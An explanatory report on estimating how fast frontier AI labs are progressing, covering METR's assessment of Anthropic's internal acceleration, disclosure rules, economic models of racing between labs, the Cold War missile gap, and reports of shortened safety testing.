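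Some forecasters build their judgment into equations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a part of the AI Futures Model that combines human labour and AI agents to estimate how much AI speeds up coding at each level of capability. It has three adjustable quantities: one is fixed by the present speed-up, another sets how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the third is the capability at which AI could take over coding entirely. This approach needs far less historical data than a factor model because theory supplies the links between variables, but the answer depends heavily on that theory.

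A combined model would be worth building if labs reported their training compute every quarter, or if independent testers scored internal models on a fixed schedule. A nowcast would then have frequent data with known errors and a target to estimate. A combined model would also be useful to someone who has to update an estimate every week and explain each change, as central banks do. For most other users, a trend line with a prediction interval, shown beside compute and time horizons, is the better choice for now.

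Index publishers could easily adopt one part of the central banks' practice now by saving a dated copy of every ECI estimate, compute estimate and careers page. Later researchers could then test a nowcast using only the data available at the time.

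## What public data miss about work inside the labs

Nearly all the capability scores in a public nowcast come from models that outsiders can use. The best check on these scores so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, because METR could compare released models with ones still inside the company.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how employees used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

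METR relied on records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

### Twice the earlier pace, or 1.4 times

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have been surprising.

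The visible part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the research group, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many internal benchmarks. Few scores link the internal and public data, so nobody can directly compare a model's AECI and ECI scores.

AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. But the interval accounts only for errors in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could be as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, or as high as 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, which illustrates Lewis's objection that benchmark results can't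 settle how far apart the hard tasks are compared with the easy ones.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, rivals' scores may have exaggerated the industry's past progress, and 1.4 would be too low.

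*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's scores did. Anthropic's scores began rising faster by a similar factor only in late 2025, and the ordinary ECI shows this too. Anthropic may therefore just have been late to benefit fully from the training methods behind reasoning models. That would also explain the 1.4, because the industry's earlier pace already included OpenAI's speed-up.

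This explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration well. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI's help with research probably played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted, and most of the evidence on that is not public.

### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much stronger than its earlier ones, in the first half of 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise not changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) METR's chart also shows several unreleased models, which continue the steeper line. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

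That is a small change in the number, but a one-time step and a new pace lead to very different predictions. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. Over the next year, it should rise by about 15 points if Mythos was only a step, or about 29 if the pace has changed.

The trend could also have both jumped and steepened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. But dprkay preferred the hypothesis that the trend had steepened more than once, to about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and about double only recently.

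Public scores showed much less of this at the time. Gemini 3 Pro set an ECI record of 153.1 in November 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 162.5, a rate of about 17 points a year and only 1.2 times Epoch AI's trend of 14. Four days after METR's report, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which raised the rate since Gemini 3 Pro to about 21 points a year, or 1.5 times the trend. Both rates depend heavily on single scores at each end, but the later multiple is close to METR's 1.4 for all developers, which is the fairer comparison because the public record also includes every lab. An outsider in October would have had good reason to think that little had changed.

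### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but calls this judgment very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts the guess into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

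The interviews suggest how AI might be helping. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

AI would have to speed up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in two steps. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute had supplied a third of the old pace and still grows at the old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress:

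old pace: ⅓ from compute + ⅔ from algorithms = 1

new pace: ⅓ from compute + 5⁄3 from algorithms = 2

Algorithms would then have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If compute had accounted for half of the old pace, the figure would be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

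speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows as before, labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work.

The match only weakly supports either number. Staff voted in the polls with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on the square root. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, the required increase would be only about 3 to 5 times before the adjustment for harder ideas.

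The finding is also evidence about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if a shortage of compute for experiments strictly limited progress, extra labour could not have doubled its pace. A weaker compute bottleneck could still appear later. The argument also depends on AI labour having caused most of the speed-up, which is the part of METR's estimate that outsiders are least able to check.

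### What informed outsiders had expected

Many well-informed people outside the labs had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues, who are professional AI forecasters, called METR's result "very unexpected". They calculated that the result put AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027, their 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

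As a result, the same forecasters moved their dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the team, had given a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a lab would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, every member of the team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

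Some outsiders had doubted the signs of a speed-up in Anthropic's own disclosures. When power users of one model reported a median speed-up of two times, a commentator quoted in *wunan's Shortform* suspected that these self-reports were too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. These doubts were reasonable, since earlier METR research had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also have been correct at the time, because the October polls asked about a newer internal model.

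Other outsiders came closer by taking the disclosures more seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling labour is far from enough to double the overall pace, so even this estimate was probably low.

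Patel (2026), a close observer of AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and thought AI might match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years or even months. He changed his view partly because of METR's report and partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check.

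Most of these forecasters moved in the same direction when they got a summary of inside evidence, which suggests that the public data had left out something they considered important. METR has not proved the sceptics wrong, however, because Greenblatt's upper figure of 1.3 is also the lower end of the range that METR would not have found surprising.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the same question three months before METR's assessment. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement.

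The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in it was just below two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

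The factor of two matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Around the start of November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

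METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public statement may still have been literally true, because it compared the pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's factor of two compares the pace with the past and includes speed-ups from other causes. If AI explains 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution in October was only a factor of 1.7. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is too imprecise for nowcasting, since it describes a speed-up of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97.

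METR had also objected to the evidence in Anthropic's previous report, from February, which concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

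### What readers cannot check

Under the agreement for the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

METR lists information it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check the 80% estimate or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year. dprkay notes that the report also redacts one researcher's preferred explanation for the speed-up, calling it a "[redacted non-AI factor]".

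Even people who see the evidence might not be able to settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

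Readers have to trust METR's judgment instead, "much more than would be ideal" in its own words. METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### OpenAI's figures on research by agents

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

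If the slope in METR's time-horizon formula is 1, a rise in success from 23% to 46% means the horizon grew 2.85-fold in seven months, or doubled about every 4.6 months. That is a little slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling time on its own tasks. But a slope of 0.6 would give a doubling about every 2.8 months. Calculating the pace from OpenAI's two percentages therefore requires knowing how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

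The tasks may also have changed. Researchers choose what to hand to an agent and will probably hand over harder work as agents improve, so the rise in the success rate could understate the agents' improvement. No outsider has checked OpenAI's figures the way METR checked Anthropic's. The OpenAI figures also measure how much work agents can do, which may be quite different from how much faster its models are improving.

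OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, according to the company's figures. dprkay estimated from an earlier OpenAI chart that daily spending at the 90th percentile of researchers doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 in mid-August. The cost to OpenAI is probably much lower than the list price.

### The delay between internal use and release

The most useful date in METR's data may be the day most of a lab's employees could first use a model, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Outsiders rarely know this date, but a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access and release as separate events for Claude Mythos Preview.

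A constant delay makes a public nowcast late but doesn't distort its estimate of a steady pace. A changing delay does:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − growth of the delay)

Suppose a lab's release delay grows from two months to four over a year. Its public models then advance by only ten months' worth of internal progress, so the public pace understates the internal pace by 17%. If the lab instead cuts the delay from four months to two over a year, the public pace overstates the internal pace by 17%, even though research has not sped up.

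Faster progress also widens the gap in capability, even if the delay stays the same. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month delay leaves the public 3.5 points behind the lab, and at 28 points a year the gap is 7 points.

Not every internal model is far ahead of public ones. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and dprkay took them to be other versions of the same models. Their scores differed from the public versions' by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The gap between internal and public models is probably largest when a lab holds back a whole generation.

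### Chinese labs

Outsiders know much less about what happens inside Chinese labs. Nobody appears to have published an assessment like METR's of a Chinese lab. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they went public, but not the capability of their unreleased models.

Outsiders can test the released models, and many Chinese labs make this easier by letting anyone download them. METR has tested models from Alibaba and DeepSeek (METR, 2025). It also estimated a time horizon of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the same set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from the same month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 53 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that threefold difference is a lag of a little over six months.

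DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The estimate is fairly credible because it doesn't flatter the company, but DeepSeek presumably compared V4 only with models it could see. If American labs are using better models internally, DeepSeek's true lag is longer, unless it also has a better model it hasn't released.

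### What the rules require labs to disclose

Most disclosure rules for frontier AI take effect when a company releases a model. Three sets of rules matter most: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows SB 53, and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. They fill only some of the gaps:

| What outsiders lack | Closest requirement | What stays hidden |
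|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal models | SB 53: regular summaries of risk assessments to a state agency, by default every three months | The summaries aren't public and don't have to cover pace |
| Serious safety incidents | SB 53: a report to the state within 15 days; RAISE Act: within 72 hours | Most details of individual cases |
| Very large training runs | AI Act: notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching a compute threshold | The notice isn't public |
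| Results of risk tests | SB 53 and the Code: a report around the time of release | Results for models the lab never releases |
| Best internal benchmark score | None | The score |
| Date of first internal use | None | The length of the delay |

SB 53 comes closest to what a nowcast needs, because it covers internal use and sets a regular reporting schedule. But a lab could comply fully without telling anyone how fast its models are improving.

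One proposal would fill that gap by having each lab publish, on fixed dates, the best score any of its models had achieved on an agreed index, including unreleased models. Labs could then no longer choose when outsiders learn about their progress, and nowcasts would have the official figure they now lack.

Even good quarterly scores would take time to reveal a change of pace. If each score had an independent error of 2 points, two scores three months apart would give the annual pace with a typical error of 11 points, nearly as large as the pace itself. Five scores over a full year would reduce the error to 2.5 points, enough to distinguish 14 points a year from 28 with some confidence. This estimate would not depend on when the lab chose to release anything.

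Labs that worry the scores would help their rivals can evidently disclose how good a model is without revealing how they built it. Anthropic let METR publish AECI scores for unreleased models under neutral names such as "Model 2", but redacted details of how it had achieved them.

The rule would also have to define which models count, because a lab has many half-trained and experimental versions at any time. A workable definition, based on METR's date, is that a model counts from the day most employees can use it. This would miss models restricted to a small research team, so the rule would need a separate provision for them.

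## Racing and how it differs from fast progress

A lab is racing if it develops faster, or takes less care, than it would without rivals to catch or stay ahead of. Speed alone therefore can't prove racing or rule it out, even if every lab published its best internal score each quarter. For example, a lab that would like to slow down but keeps its usual pace for fear of being overtaken is racing, although its benchmark trend doesn't change.

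Some borderline cases:

| Case | Racing? | Corner-cutting? |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips speed up every lab, and each would have bought them anyway | No | No |
| A lab speeds up by copying a method that a rival published | No | No |
| A lab cuts its prices to match a rival's | No | No |
| After a rival's launch, a lab hires more testers and finishes the same tests in half the time | Yes | No |
| A lab with no rivals skips promised tests to bring in revenue sooner | No | Yes |
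| A lab skips promised tests to beat a rival model that turns out not to exist | Yes | Yes |

The copied method is a hard case. A rival caused the speed-up, but the lab would have sped up just as much if a university had published the method, so competition was not the reason. Ordinary competition overlaps with racing wherever it affects how fast or how carefully a lab works, and the result can be harmless, as with the extra testers.

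If a lab with no competitors breaks a promise in its hurry for revenue, it is cutting corners, because breaking a promise counts as cutting corners whatever the reason. If the lab has competitors and its investors threaten to move their money to one of them, the pressure for revenue comes from rivalry, and the lab is racing.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines a firm as racing when it develops at maximum speed, whatever its motive. Speed is easier to observe than motive, but this definition would count a lone lab developing at maximum speed and miss a lab that rivals had pushed from slow to moderately fast.

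### A model of trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

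A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e ÷ μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

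s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 3 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 40% |
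| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble in that case and the best of five is rarely weak. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, making every team's capability public lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

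A public nowcast would tell labs more about one another, so this model gives some reason to worry about publishing one. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and they risk a shared disaster when capabilities get ahead of safety. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

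The conclusions differ largely because teams in the older model choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint or cheating. Labs choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant here, provided labs believe the nowcast.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. When the risk is intermediate, either behavior can sustain itself, so an outsider who knew the risks and profits exactly still couldn't tell from them whether the firms were racing.

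### How much slower a coordinated pace would be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the difference between racing and a pace that labs would choose together. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main version, three labs decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable:

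| Arrangement | Share of compute for this research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs, set to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going slower helps because safety research has more time to reduce the danger of each new level of capability. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total risk by enough. The required reduction, in percent a month, is

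common rule: r = 0.25

racing: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25

where r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the commercial leader. κ measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of becoming that leader.

The requirement is higher under racing than under a common rule for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own loss, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75. Second, the labs compete for the prize, which adds another 7.5. Under a common rule no lab gets ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize.

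The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then set κ so that this share would be the labs' best choice. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced this fast, and how much a common rule would slow them, but it doesn't show that they do race this fast.

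The importance of the prize depends heavily on these assumptions. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count the full harm of its own speed, removing the contest closes only 39% of it. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

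When that chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because labs would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5–10%, but those estimates aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, so the right figure for the model is probably higher. The fit also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

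The direction of the result is more robust than its size. The racing requirement is always higher than the common one, so racing labs go faster as long as an extra month of delay prevents more harm at higher speeds. Increasing the number of labs from two to four or five shortens takeoff from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a small race for money, each as a company competing with one other. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

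In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more money right away. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. This risk rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

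Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both risk groups.

The rate was 64% in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people played. Also, 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other traits, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

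The main findings come from exploratory analyses, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In a simple analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In fuller analyses, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. In the preregistered type of analysis, they were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

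The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one full version (p = 0.048) and by 27% in another, which was not significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step behind was estimated to lower the odds.

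Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one, and the definition of racing requires that comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the link between an opponent's move and a participant's next choice may not be causal.

### Why labs speeding up together proves little

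Outsiders who study real labs have the same problem without the controlled setting. Suppose two labs both start developing faster in the same year. The argument against concluding that they are racing has four premises:

1. A lab is racing only if it is faster or less careful than it would be without rivals.
2. Outsiders can't observe what the lab would do without rivals.
3. They therefore have to infer racing from patterns, such as labs speeding up together.
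4. Labs that ignored one another would also speed up together if they got the same new chips, learned the same methods or benefited from the same investment boom.

So labs speeding up together doesn't establish that they are racing. The fourth premise is plainly true of AI, where labs buy from a few chipmakers and several adopted reasoning models within months of one another. The third premise is the most open to challenge, because some evidence is directly about a lab's reasons.

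A little algebra shows why more data on speed wouldn't help. Suppose that

change in A's speed = b × change in B's speed + shared causes + A's own causes

and that the same equation holds for B with the labs swapped. Here b measures how strongly each lab reacts to the other. If b is 0.5 and there are no shared causes, the two labs' changes have a correlation of 2b ÷ (1 + b²) = 0.8. If b is 0 and the shared causes vary four times as much as each lab's own causes, the correlation is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), which is also 0.8. A longer record would measure the 0.8 more precisely without showing which explanation was right.

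Labs that don't react to each other's speed may still be racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that race at maximum speed do so whatever the other firm does. In Gan's main calibration, if one lab slowed slightly, its rivals wouldn't change speed, even though the prize drives most of their haste.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

A surprise event that affects only one lab can help measure how much another lab reacts to it. Suppose a fire in A's data centre slows A by 10%, and B then slows by 5%. The fire didn't change B's chips or methods, so B was probably reacting to A, and the ratio of the two changes gives b = 0.5.

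A speed-up by B could also be a reaction. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Events suitable for testing this are rare. A rival's surprise launch is not a clean test, because other labs may speed up after learning from it what is technically possible.

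The order of moves can rule out some explanations, since a reaction can't come before its cause. But a shared cause may reach labs at different times. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, for example, could be a reaction to OpenAI's earlier one, or, as nostalgebraist suggested, Anthropic may just have mastered the same training methods later. Labs may also react to rumours about unreleased models, so the public order of events could be the reverse of the true one. Event studies of launches have these problems too, and they test when labs release models more than how fast they develop them.

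Internal documents are the most direct evidence of racing. The best evidence would be two versions of a testing plan, dated just before and just after a rival's announcement. If the lab had cut testing from four weeks to two and gave the announcement as its reason, the earlier plan would be a good guide to what it would have done otherwise. Even then, staff might be using the rival as an excuse for a cut they already wanted.

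Public statements are weaker evidence for the same reason. Gan notes that people in the industry object to slowing down because a rival could take the lead. They may well believe this, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that doesn't want to slow down. Outsiders would usually need a court, a regulator, a whistleblower or an agreement like METR's with Anthropic to see the documents.

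### The missile gap

Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear weapons from one continent to another. US intelligence estimates of this "missile gap" changed enormously within two years:

| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers in mid-to-late 1961 | Soviet launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
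| February 1960 | 140–200 | – |
| August 1960 | – | 200–700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The February 1960 figures come from a declassified Defense Department history. Day reports in *Of myths and missiles* that the Soviet Union had actually deployed four ICBMs at the time.

The August 1960 estimate in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* was based on limited evidence. The analysts had no direct evidence of the production rate and couldn't positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They relied partly on arguments about Soviet strategy and manufacturing habits. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy favoured a projection of 200 launchers, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting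 it aside as insufficient led to overestimates.

By early September 1961, estimates of Soviet long-range missile strength ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a document published by the State Department. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* records that new evidence lowered the official estimate to 10–25 later that month. The Air Force still thought there were about 50. Even the low end of the official range was more than twice the true number.

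Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* attributes the mistaken U.S. belief in a missile gap to Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements, limited intelligence, biased analysis, and the real success of Soviet missile tests. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that analysts had projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy rather than how many it was likely to deploy. The September 1961 U.S. intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had probably chosen to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one.

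After the Soviet missile and satellite successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Some of that effort was a response to real Soviet progress, but the missile force it feared mostly didn't exist. The United States was still racing by the definition used here, which depends on what a country believes its rival is doing.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with estimates of a lab's compute, because they also measure capacity rather than plans. American analysts eventually settled the question with the help of spy planes and satellites, which let them look for the missiles themselves, but a lab that feared a rival had a secret model would have no comparable way to check.

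## Observable signs of cut corners on safety

A lab's benchmark scores may not change when it skips safety work, because skipping that work doesn't necessarily make the lab faster. The evidence has to come from the safety work itself. Outsiders can sometimes find out how long a lab tested a model, when it published the system card, how it changed its safety policy, who left its safety teams and how much compute those teams had.

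Each of these signs also appears at labs that are cutting nothing. Suppose that labs cut corners on 20% of releases, and that a sign appears in 70% of those releases and 30% of the others. Out of 100 releases, 20 involve cut corners, and 14 of those show the sign. So do 24 of the other 80. The chance that a release with the sign involved cut corners is therefore

14 ÷ (14 + 24) = 37%

Without the sign, the chance that a release involved cut corners is 6 ÷ (6 + 56), or 10%. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. They show that a sign can be more than twice as common in careless releases and still come from a careful release most of the time. A sign that careful labs almost never produce would be far more useful. If it appeared in 50% of releases with cut corners and 1% of the others, seeing it would raise the chance to 93%.

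### Shorter testing

In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, and that one tester called the change "reckless". The Financial Times story relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

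A shorter test can involve just as much work. Twenty testers working for one week put in as many hours as four testers do in five weeks, and automated tests can shorten the schedule further. A small update to a model that the lab has already tested may also need less testing. However, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times reported fewer resources as well as less time, and adding testers would explain only the shorter time. People who dislike a change are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think it works well, though.

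Nobody can say how common cuts to safety testing time are, because labs rarely publish how long they test. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page on AI companies' conduct, says testing time fell by more than 95% between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. That figure compares six months for GPT-4 with the time one report said o3 testers had, so it may not reflect the change in OpenAI's total testing.

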